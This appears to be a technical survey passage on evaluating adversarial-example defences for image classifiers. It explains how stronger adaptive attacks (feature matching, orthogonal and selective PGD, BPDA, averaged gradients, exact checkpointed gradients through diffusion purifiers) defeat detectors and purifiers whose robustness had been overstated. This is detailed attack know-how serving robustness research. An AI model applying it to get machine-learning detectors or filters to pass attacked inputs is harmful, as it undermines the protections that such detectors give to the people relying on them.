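Tramèr and colleagues first ignored the detector and ran PGD on the only term of the class score that mattered, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The KL detector caught only 20% of the resulting images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. PGD usually pushes images well past the decision boundary, so these images probably had class probabilities more like those of clean images. The detector's earlier success seems to have depended on a peculiarity of C&W examples.

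Getting the remaining images past the detector took a different loss. Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and did not work. Instead, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and solved

minimise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

where Φ(x) stands for the VGG features of an image. The generative model sees only these features. If they match closely, the classifier gives x′ the label of x_t and the detector sees the class probabilities of an ordinary clean image. There is one goal and no λ to tune. This feature-matching attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

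The MNIST classifier takes pixels directly. The defence is randomised and sometimes mislabels clean images by chance. Adversarial examples against the defence worked on about 90% of runs. When the randomness was fixed, PGD on the classifier reached 100% success by stopping as soon as an image also passed the detector.

### Other ways to avoid combining losses

Feature matching also works on the final logits. A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the predicted class loses too much of its lead over another class. C&W examples fail this test because they lie close to the decision boundary, and PGD examples fail because their initial lead is unusually large. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues made attacked images match the logits of a clean image from another class, the detector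 caught 17%. When they also averaged the matching loss over random noise, it caught none and was more likely to reject clean images than attacked ones.

Roth and colleagues had already tried averaging over noise, but they used the usual PGD loss, which still made the classifier too confident. Feature matching would probably work less well against adversarially trained networks, because they make it hard to match another image's features.

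Another detector, by Hu and colleagues, makes two checks. An image should keep roughly the same class probabilities when noise is added, and a gradient attack should be able to change its label within a few steps. The designers attacked it with a sum of four losses, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a very confident adversarial example x′ and blended it with the original image x:

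x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

If the blend passed the noise check but was too far from the decision boundary, they moved it closer, and if it was too close, they moved it back. A binary search over α usually found an image that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two more general changes to PGD. One of these, Selective PGD, attacks the classifier at each step if the classifier does not yet return the target class, and attacks the detector if it does. The attack by Yin and colleagues already alternated in this way, but alternating could not help when the second loss was raising the wrong detector's score.

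Selective PGD can also go back and forth, because a step against the detector may undo the previous step against the classifier. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If a is the best direction against the classifier and b the best direction against the detector, the step against the classifier becomes

a − (a·b / b·b) b

In the two-pixel example, a is (2, 1) and b is (−1, 0), so the step against the classifier is (0, 1). It makes progress of 1 against the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged. The matching step against the detector is (−0.2, 0.4), which makes progress of 0.2 and leaves the classifier loss unchanged. If the two directions were exactly opposite, both steps would be zero.

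Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four previously unbroken detectors. The first plants patterns in the classifier during training so that attacks drawn to them leave a recognisable trace. The second reads the classifier's internal values, the third compares the classifier with a similar one that receives a transformed image, and the fourth uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. An attack succeeded only if the classifier returned a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates at ε = 0.01, with detector thresholds that reject 5% or 50% of clean images.

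| Detector | Original evaluation | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 50% | Selective, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 50.5% |
| Internal values | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 16.3% | 44.1% |
| Classifier and twin | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% | 49.1% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 54% | not run |

At ε = 0.031 and the 5% setting, every attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The last row needs some caution because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the final part of its detector, an ensemble that is hard to differentiate, with a small neural network. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the attacked images evaded their own versions.

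Neither method is always better. Orthogonal PGD did much worse than selective PGD against the second detector, so an evaluator should run both and count the better result for each image. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

Designers now often include an attack on the detector, but its quality varies. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both, then maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight to balance the two terms. Unless their scales are similar, one term can dominate the search, so the attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) instead strengthens the detector by training it on adversarial examples.

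### Fixing the false-positive rate

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector rejects, because a detector that rejects every image catches every attack. In Bryniarski's results, Selective PGD succeeded against the second detector 83% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 44.1% of the time at a rate of 50% with the same budget.

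Two detectors are comparable only at the same false-positive rate, measured for the whole defence. Two detectors that each reject 1% of clean images may together reject up to 2%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, along with the full ROC curve if possible. Many later papers use 5%. The area under the ROC curve is less useful because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would deploy. The first detector in Bryniarski's study did better than chance only at false-positive rates above 70%.

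The threshold should be set on clean images not used in training, and it should stay fixed during the attack. Li and colleagues set theirs on training images, so their detectors may reject more than 5% of new clean images. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) divides its clean images into three groups: one to train the detector, one to put its scores on a common scale and one to set the threshold. If the last group has 999 images and the threshold is the 950th-lowest score, a new clean image from the same source has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it.

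Papers also define "false positive" differently. Yin and colleagues use it for an adversarial image that the defence accepts, whereas it usually means a clean image that the defence rejects. Their "true positive rate" of 95% on clean images is therefore a false-positive rate of 5% in the usual sense.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) helps to judge whether a detection claim is plausible. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The clean original is within that distance, so the search finds an image unless the detector wrongly rejects the original. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust defence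 accepts only correctly labelled images.

The search would take far too long to run, but the argument shows what else must be true if a detector's claimed detection rate is correct. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed rates implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built.

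## Preprocessing stages skipped or approximated by the attack

Many defences leave the classifier as it is and process the image first, by removing noise, compressing the image or rebuilding it from a model of clean images. This stage doesn't reject any inputs, so the attacker only has to fool the classifier, but a gradient-based attack has to pass a gradient back through the stage. Some evaluators have skipped the stage, some have replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass, and others have differentiated through it. This choice often explains most of the reported robustness.

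### Attacks that skip the stage

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) describes a defence against L0 attacks, which may change only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. The defence uses a cosine transform like the one in JPEG, which represents most of an image with a few large coefficients that altered pixels rarely fit. It keeps the k largest coefficients as its estimate of the image, treats the t pixels that differ most from that estimate as the attack, subtracts the difference at those pixels, and repeats.

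Suppose an image has four pixels with the value 5, and an attacker raises the last one to 9. With k = 1, the estimate of the image is a uniform grey. The first estimate is the average, 6, which the last pixel exceeds by 3. Subtracting 3 from that pixel leaves 5, 5, 5 and 6, with an average of 5.25. The pixel's attacked value of 9 exceeds this new average by 3.75. After a few more rounds, the estimates settle at the correct values of 5 for the image and 4 for the attack.

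Bafna and colleagues ran the L0 version of C&W on the classifier alone and applied the correction to the finished images. Accuracy rose from 0% to 72.8% on MNIST and to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. They also told the defence how many pixels the attack had changed in each image, which a real defender would not know. They considered an attacker who works backwards from the correction, but they believed the defence was non-differentiable and could not see how such an attack would work.

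Tramèr and colleagues found that every step was already differentiable. Keeping the largest coefficients lets their gradients through and blocks the rest, so they only had to rewrite the procedure in a library that computes gradients automatically. They then ran the same C&W attack on the correction and classifier together, which changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

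The original results had also included a warning sign. Under another attack, the defence kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed, even though earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

The attack does not contradict the theorem that Bafna and colleagues proved about their method. The theorem limits how far the recovered image can be from a compressed copy of the original, provided that few enough pixels change. It does not guarantee a correct label, since a classifier can mislabel an image very close to one it labels correctly. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested starting the procedure from random values to make it harder to exploit, but did not do so in their experiments because existing attacks were not aimed at their defence.

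There was even less reason to skip the stage in the second case. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. A denoiser trained to restore pixel values raised accuracy at ε = 4/255 only from 14.5% to 20.0%. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left. Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's logits match those for the clean image. This version had 75.2% accuracy at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. A related version came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

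Liao and colleagues called these attacks white-box, but they computed them on the classifier without the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that these are oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's terms.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0%, and every attempt to produce a chosen wrong label succeeded. The attack didn't need to remove or approximate the denoiser because it is a differentiable network with no randomness.

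Athalye and Carlini also object to presenting oblivious tests as evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as extremely weak, to show that some defences fail even against it. Many published defences already pass that test, and a serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence.

### Identity stand-ins and averaging

In the same note, Athalye and Carlini attacked Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The replacement step is not differentiable, so they used BPDA for it and again reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. They also tried to make the defence return a label they had chosen. This worked 97% of the time, counting a success only if the randomised defence returned that label in at least nine of ten runs.

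ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, resembles Pixel Deflection but was evaluated more carefully. It deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which treats the image as a table of numbers and assumes that its rows are mostly combinations of a few patterns. The classifier trains on many such reconstructions. The designers attacked it with PGD, replacing the whole preprocessing step with the identity function on the backward pass. They restarted the attack several times but did not average over the random masks at each step.

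Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks per step.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| Identity BPDA, average of 40 masks | 15% | 32% |

Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 1, and the random mask adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single mask gives the right sign about 63% of the time. Averaging over 40 masks reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.47 and gives the right sign about 98% of the time. Restarting the attack does not have this effect, because every restart still takes noisy steps.

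The 32% is lower than the 40% or more that the same network achieves with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's designers generated the training examples with their own attack, which was probably too weak to find the worst ones. Using this attack therefore weakened the defence as well as making it look more robust.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether the identity function was a reasonable approximation of the preprocessing. For this version of ME-Net it was not, because the matrix estimation barely filled the gaps and its output was roughly the masked image. They tried a more faithful gradient that passed through the mask and used the identity only for the estimation, but this attack did slightly worse, which shows that a closer approximation doesn't always give a stronger attack.

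The classifier in ME-Net, the purifying defence mentioned earlier, was somewhat robust even with the preprocessing removed. Its gradients also formed recognisable patterns, as they do in adversarially trained networks, which supports the idea that training on incomplete images had helped. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that no attack on the full defence would get far below 15%. This is plausible, but an attack on the full defence might also exploit the preprocessing.

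The same averaged attack reduced the accuracy of a slower version of ME-Net, which uses a different estimation method, to 13%.

### Defense-GAN and its search loop

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced each image with a newly generated one. They trained a generator G to turn short random vectors z into images that resemble clean training data. At test time, the defence looks for the vector that minimises

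‖G(z) − x‖²

using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. It then classifies the best G(z) instead of x. The adversarial change should disappear, because G has learned to produce only images like the clean ones.

On MNIST, one of Samangouei and colleagues' classifiers had 99.7% accuracy on clean images, 98.8% under a single-step attack at ε = 0.3, and 98.9% under C&W. They described both attacks as white-box and attributed the robustness to the search loop, because an attacker has to carry the gradient back through all 200 steps. With only 25 steps, accuracy under the single-step attack was 94.7%, and they concluded that a longer loop makes the defence more robust. But a longer loop also makes the gradient harder to use, so accuracy would rise in the same way if the loop only masked the gradient, and the same problem arises with diffusion purifiers.

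Samangouei and colleagues also seem to have used a weak C&W attack. They fixed c at 100 and ran only 100 steps, without the usual search for a suitable c. Their attack left the undefended classifier with 14.1% accuracy, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeds on every image.

Athalye and colleagues tried two attacks that avoid the search loop. The first assumes that the defence always finds the closest image that G can produce. An attacker then only needs an image G(z) that is near the original and that the classifier gets wrong, because a perfect search would return it unchanged. This attack differentiates through G just once, and it always succeeded against the idealised defence. It did not work on the real defence, whose search is only approximate, so someone who tested only the idealised version would have concluded that the defence had no robustness.

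Their second attack used BPDA on the real search and succeeded on 50% of MNIST images with reasonably small L2 changes. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy by 45% on MNIST and 59% on Fashion-MNIST. Any of these figures rules out the near-perfect robustness reported in the original evaluation, but the remaining robustness may not be real. BPDA treats the search as the identity function when computing gradients, which may poorly approximate how the search responds to a changed pixel.

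### Mixing the image with others

Mixup inference, another defence by Pang and colleagues, is easy to differentiate. It blends the input x with K random images and averages the classifier's logits z over the blends:

ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ)

In the stronger version, K is 15 and each sₖ is an image that the classifier labels differently from x. Blending shrinks an adversarial change of 8/255 to 4.8/255, but it shrinks the contrast of the original image by the same factor, so the change is no smaller relative to the image. Its designers expected blending to help partly because it shrinks the change, and partly because it moves the input far from the original image, while an adversarial change might work only near the image it was made for.

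The re-test by Tramèr and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier without mixing | 42.5% |
| With mixing, oblivious attack | 63.4% |
| With mixing, designers' adaptive attack | about 57% |
| With mixing, PGD through the mixing step | 43.9% |

Mixing appeared to add about 21 points of robustness under the oblivious attack and 14 under the designers' adaptive attack, but only 1.4 when the attack included the mixing step. A longer search might eliminate even that gain. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after 50 steps because each step has to process all 15 blends.

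The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the finished perturbations, which can cancel out. If one run raises a pixel by 8 and another lowers it by 8, the average leaves the pixel unchanged, even if each perturbation would have worked on its own. The re-test instead averaged the gradients over the blends at every step, so that all the blends contributed to one perturbation. The designers' appendix describes something close to this better attack, and Tramèr and colleagues learned only by reading the code that the designers had used the weaker one. They had been suspicious because the adaptive attack did hardly more damage than the oblivious one.

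### Compression, with four ways to get a gradient

Recent evaluations often try several of these treatments on the same defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a purifier on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after ten steps of PGD at 4/255. In every column, the finished adversarial images went through the full defence.

| Compression model | No attack | Classifier alone | Through the compressor | Identity stand-in | Learned stand-in |
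|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

The learned stand-in is a separate network that imitates the compressor and supplies the gradient on the backward pass. Because JPEG includes rounding, Räber and colleagues used a smooth version of JPEG for the third column.

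Hyperprior and HiFiC need opposite treatment. Hyperprior's own gradient is useless to an attacker, and replacing it with random noise made almost no difference. Differentiating through the whole defence would therefore have made Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust, although an attack using a learned stand-in leaves it with 1% accuracy. For HiFiC, using the identity as the stand-in would have given an accuracy of 44.7% instead of 11.8%. The identity approximates HiFiC poorly, probably because HiFiC fills in plausible texture that was not in the input.

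Räber and colleagues conclude that compression is harder to attack when it is realistic, meaning that its output looks like a natural photograph. CRDR provides the best test because its realism is adjustable. When they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.1% to 19.2% at high realism and from 16.2% to 7.7% at low realism. The more realistic setting therefore remained more accurate under the stronger attack, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the difference.

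CRDR's absolute robustness is much less clear. At the high setting, accuracy after ten attack steps was nearly twice as high as after 400, and the loss varies far more sharply around an attacked image with CRDR than without it. Räber and colleagues accept that this indicates some gradient masking at both settings, and argue only that realism does not add to it. A better attack could therefore still lower accuracy at both settings. When they put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, every one became less accurate under attack.

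Some defences compress and decompress an image repeatedly. An attack on such a defence was much stronger when it used fewer rounds than the defence, and Räber and colleagues attribute most of the apparent robustness to gradient masking. Leaving out some rounds keeps the compressor's general effect but shortens the path the gradient has to travel.

### A patch defence attacked as a whole and through its detection module

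*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for systems that locate people in images. The attacker prints a pattern on a card or clothing so that the system misses the person. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes but must stay within a certain area.

The defence uses a wavelet transform to measure how sharply brightness changes at each place and scale in the image. It blurs any region where this measure exceeds a threshold, then passes the image to the person detector. The team tried three attacks on it. One follows the gradient through the whole defence, and another adds a penalty on the wavelet measurements. The third restricts the adversarial pattern to a narrow range of greys so that its brightness changes can never reach the threshold. The figures are average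 precision, which falls when the system misses people or reports people who are not there.

| Attack | Ordinary person detector | Adversarially trained person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Through the whole defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| With a wavelet penalty | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Narrow range of greys | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The narrow range worked best against the ordinary detector and worst against the adversarially trained one, which had learned to resist faint changes. This is good evidence that the two parts of the defence complement each other. Zhang and colleagues rightly use the strongest attack in each column as their result.

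The attacks could still be stronger. The blurring is differentiable, but a threshold determines which regions are blurred, so the first attack gets no useful gradient for avoiding the blur. The wavelet penalty provides one, but its weight is fixed at 1 and it keeps pushing down measurements that are already below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet avoided both problems by searching for the weight and penalising only the excess over the threshold. The third attack limits its range of greys more than necessary, since a pattern that changes gradually could use a wider range without triggering the blur.

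Zhang and colleagues also compared their defence with others under adaptive attack, but they attacked four of the rival preprocessing defences using only the identity stand-in. One of the four is based on JPEG. In the compression tests on ImageNet, JPEG had 18.7% accuracy when the attack used the identity and 5.2% when it used a learned stand-in, so these rivals may be weaker than the comparison suggests.

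## Diffusion models that clean the input

Defense-GAN and repeated compression both run a long loop before the classifier, and part of their apparent robustness came from the loop's length. Purifiers built on diffusion models may run a neural network a hundred times or more for each image, so evaluators could rarely compute their gradients directly. The published robustness of these defences depends heavily on the method evaluators used instead.

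### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. Its designers add random noise to clean images in many small steps, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. It can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead starts from the image to be classified. It adds a moderate amount of noise, runs the denoising steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

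The noise goes in all at once:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's α is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An adversarial change of 8/255 is 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times larger. The model then removes the noise in 100 steps.

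Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the amount of noise in a purifier with five denoising steps. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

In theory, DiffPure adds enough noise to make a clean image and its attacked version nearly indistinguishable, and the model should then return something that looks like a clean image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that this assumes the denoiser behaves correctly on attacked images. But the denoiser is also a neural network, and an attack that follows the gradient through it can change its output.

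### Four ways to get a gradient

Ordinary backpropagation stores every network run, so 100 denoising steps take too much memory. With 40 GB of graphics memory, Lee and Kim could fit about 20 steps. Evaluators have used four methods to get around this limit.

BPDA avoids the problem by treating the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass. Many purifier designers considered it the strongest attack available.

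The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, treats denoising as a differential equation. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input. It needs very little memory because it reconstructs each intermediate image along the way instead of storing them all. The gradient is exact in theory, but the reconstruction has numerical errors. For example, suppose each step shrinks a number by 10%, so that 1 becomes 0.9. Solving the same equation backwards adds 10% of 0.9 and gives 0.99. After 100 steps forwards and 100 back, the original 1 has become 0.37. The example exaggerates the error, but it shows how the method can compute gradients for images that the defence never produced.

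Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Their attack on DiffPure used 20 steps instead of 100, which made ordinary backpropagation feasible. They then ran the finished images through the real defence, so this is a transfer test from a reduced pipeline that closely resembles the full one.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients. On the forward pass, it stores only the image after each step and the random noise used, and discards the network's intermediate values. On the backward pass, it reruns the last step from its stored image, computes the gradient across that step, discards the intermediate values again and moves to the step before. A CIFAR-10 image is only 3,072 numbers, so storing a hundred of them takes little space. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill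 and Cai, 2026) found that memory use stayed constant however many steps the purifier took, while computing time doubled. The gradient is exact for one random draw, so the attack still has to average over several draws with EOT.

### Lee and Kim's results

Lee and Kim re-tested several defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that adds and removes noise four times, steering each denoising step towards the input image. ADP is a related purifier that takes at most eight steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. DISCO uses a small network to estimate the clean colour of each pixel, without diffusion.

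| Defence | Accuracy with the earlier gradient | Accuracy with the new gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (adjoint) | 46.84% (surrogate) |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% (surrogate) |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% (exact) |
| DISCO | 47.18% (BPDA) | 0% (exact) |

The new attacks on the first three defences used PGD with 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients per step. The attack on DISCO, which is not randomised, used AutoAttack.

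They also attacked a version of DiffPure with no randomness in its denoising and only ten steps, which made exact gradients possible. Accuracy under attack was 70.47% with the adjoint method, 35.96% with exact gradients and 36.41% with a four-step surrogate. The adjoint method therefore understated the damage by about half, while the surrogate understated it by almost nothing. On the ordinary, randomised DiffPure, coarser surrogates weakened the attack. Accuracy was 46.84% with 20 steps, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four.

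The measured accuracy also depended on the attack. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with EOT, although both attacks used the surrogate's gradient. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

### Parts that make a defence weaker

SODEF adds a block to a classifier that solves a differential equation, designed so that slightly different inputs settle at the same stable point. Its designers attacked it with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on the classifier with and without the block:

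| Version attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the block | 53.69% |
| With the block, adjoint gradients | 57.76% |
| With the block, exact gradients | 49.28% |

The block had seemed to add four points of robustness, but it removed more than four. An evaluator who left it out to simplify the attack would have overstated the full pipeline's robustness.

GDMP's guidance has a similar effect. It pulls the image back towards the input to preserve its content, but the input contains the adversarial change. Under the surrogate attack, GDMP's accuracy was 38.44% with no guidance, 24.06% with the usual guidance, and 6.88% with guidance based on a measure of structural similarity. Under BPDA, accuracy was between 74% and 76% for all three, so that attack would not have revealed the problem. Guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to as much as 93.75%.

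DiffPure's designers had also reported that their purifier made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Lee and Kim attacked with better gradients and found the opposite. One such classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% on its own to 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier.

### Mistakes in the code for exact gradients

Checkpointing is simple to describe but easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, found five faults in earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers:

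- **Too few random draws.** Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 gradients per step, but the variance kept falling until about 64.
- **Mismatched times.** A common solver library stores time in a different number format from some checkpointing code. The rounding differences accumulate, and over DiffPure's 100 steps the error became as large as the gradient itself.
- **Different randomness on the two passes.** This barely affects DiffPure, but it can matter when the guidance itself uses random numbers.
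- **Missing guidance gradients.** Attacks ignored the direct effect of the input on the guidance.
- **Mixed step sizes.** The code for an attack called DiffHammer computed the denoised images with small steps but their gradients as if the steps were larger.

The missing guidance gradients did the most harm. Suppose a guided purifier returns 0.2 times its denoised image plus 0.8 times the original input. If changing the input by 1 changes the denoised image by 0.1, the output changes by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82. Code that follows only the denoising path computes a change of just 0.02.

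Guidance is also usually a gradient, so the attack needs the gradient of a gradient, and standard software does not keep the information needed to compute this by default. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes the same kind of fault in CLIPure, which cleans images through an inner optimisation loop. CLIPure had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0% when they kept the inner loop's gradients.

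For DiffPure, the corrections made less difference than the list might suggest. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy when the evaluator purified each finished image once, close to the 46.84% from the surrogate, although they used 10 attack steps and Lee and Kim used 200. An earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, with supposedly exact gradients, had left accuracy at 62.11%. Under a ten-way majority vote, exact gradients were more effective than the surrogate, lowering accuracy to 39.45% compared with 43.75%.

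The faults had also made two specialised attacks look better than they were. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffAttack adds a loss at every denoising step to disrupt the purification. DiffHammer is based on the assumption that only some random purification paths are vulnerable, and it concentrates on those. They rebuilt both attacks with correct gradients and compared them with plain AutoAttack. Against DiffPure under a majority vote, the three attacks left between 38.28% and 39.45% of images correctly classified, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 25.39% correctly classified compared with 16.8%.

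DiffHammer did better than the plain attack when a single failed purification counted as a successful attack, leaving DiffPure with 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the gap of 18 images out of 256 is larger than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer may therefore still be useful for finding occasional failures.

### How to score a defence that answers at random

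DiffPure can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An evaluator has to decide how many runs to make and how many wrong labels count as a successful attack. The table gives the chance that an image survives under each of three rules, assuming the runs are independent.

| Chance that one purification fails | One run | Ten runs, none may fail | Majority of a great many runs |
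|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | nearly 0% |

DiffHammer's designers proposed the rule that none may fail, to model an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues use it too, and call the result worst-case robustness. They also propose a better defence, which purifies every input several times and returns the most common label. They measured both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

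| Runs per check | DiffPure, none may fail | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, none may fail | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Du and colleagues object to counting an attack as successful the first time the defence misclassifies an image. They define the defence's answer as the classifier's average output over all possible purifications, and estimate that average from 50 purifications. Their attack saves its finished images, and a separate program scores them. When they repeated an attack on the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, but only from 55% to 58% with 50.

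Worst-case robustness applies to a system that purifies each submission once and lets the sender try again, such as a spam or phishing filter. If a login system blocks the user after ten attempts, the test should use ten runs. The averaged score applies to a system that purifies every input many times and combines the answers. DiffPure normally purifies once, so a high averaged score is weak evidence that it would withstand someone who can keep trying. However, switching to a vote is practical for small images. Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image once, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128.

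Their worst-case figures also need a better baseline. They check the image after each of up to 100 attack steps, so with ten runs per check, an image can be purified 1,000 times. But they measure clean accuracy, 89.06% for DiffPure, with only one run. Unaltered images would also fail more often given 1,000 chances, so some of the fall to 17.19% comes from repetition, not the attack. Running unaltered images the same number of times would show how much.

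Du and colleagues scored their own attack and DiffAttack the same way, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The DDPM purifier in the table is another diffusion defence, by Blau and colleagues.

| Purifier | Attack | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | MEFA, exact gradients | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DDPM purifier | MEFA, exact gradients | 40.20% | 35.29% |
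| DDPM purifier | DiffAttack | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Energy-based purifier | MEFA, exact gradients | 7.84% | 6.08% |

DiffAttack's own paper had reported 46.88% for DiffPure and 54.69% for the DDPM purifier. Du and colleagues see the difference as a sign of how much the scoring rule can affect results.

Averaging sometimes hurts the defence. Under MEFA it lowered the measured accuracy, because most purifications of many attacked images were already misclassified. With a smaller L2 budget of 0.5, however, averaging 50 purifications raised DiffPure's accuracy under MEFA to 77.65%, from 70.00% with one.

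The two teams' results for DiffPure largely agree when the scoring is similar. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% with averaged outputs, and Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% to 47.72% with a majority vote, though they used a larger classifier. The much lower figure of about 17% from Kassis and colleagues comes mainly from the scoring rule rather than a stronger attack.

### Energy-based purifiers

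An energy-based purifier uses a network U that gives low values, or energies, to images that resemble its training data. The purifier moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise at each step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · zₖ

where η sets the step size and zₖ is random noise. The defence that Du and colleagues tested takes 1,500 of these steps. Earlier evaluators had used BPDA, because ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory. In one of the MEFA tests it ran out after 150 steps.

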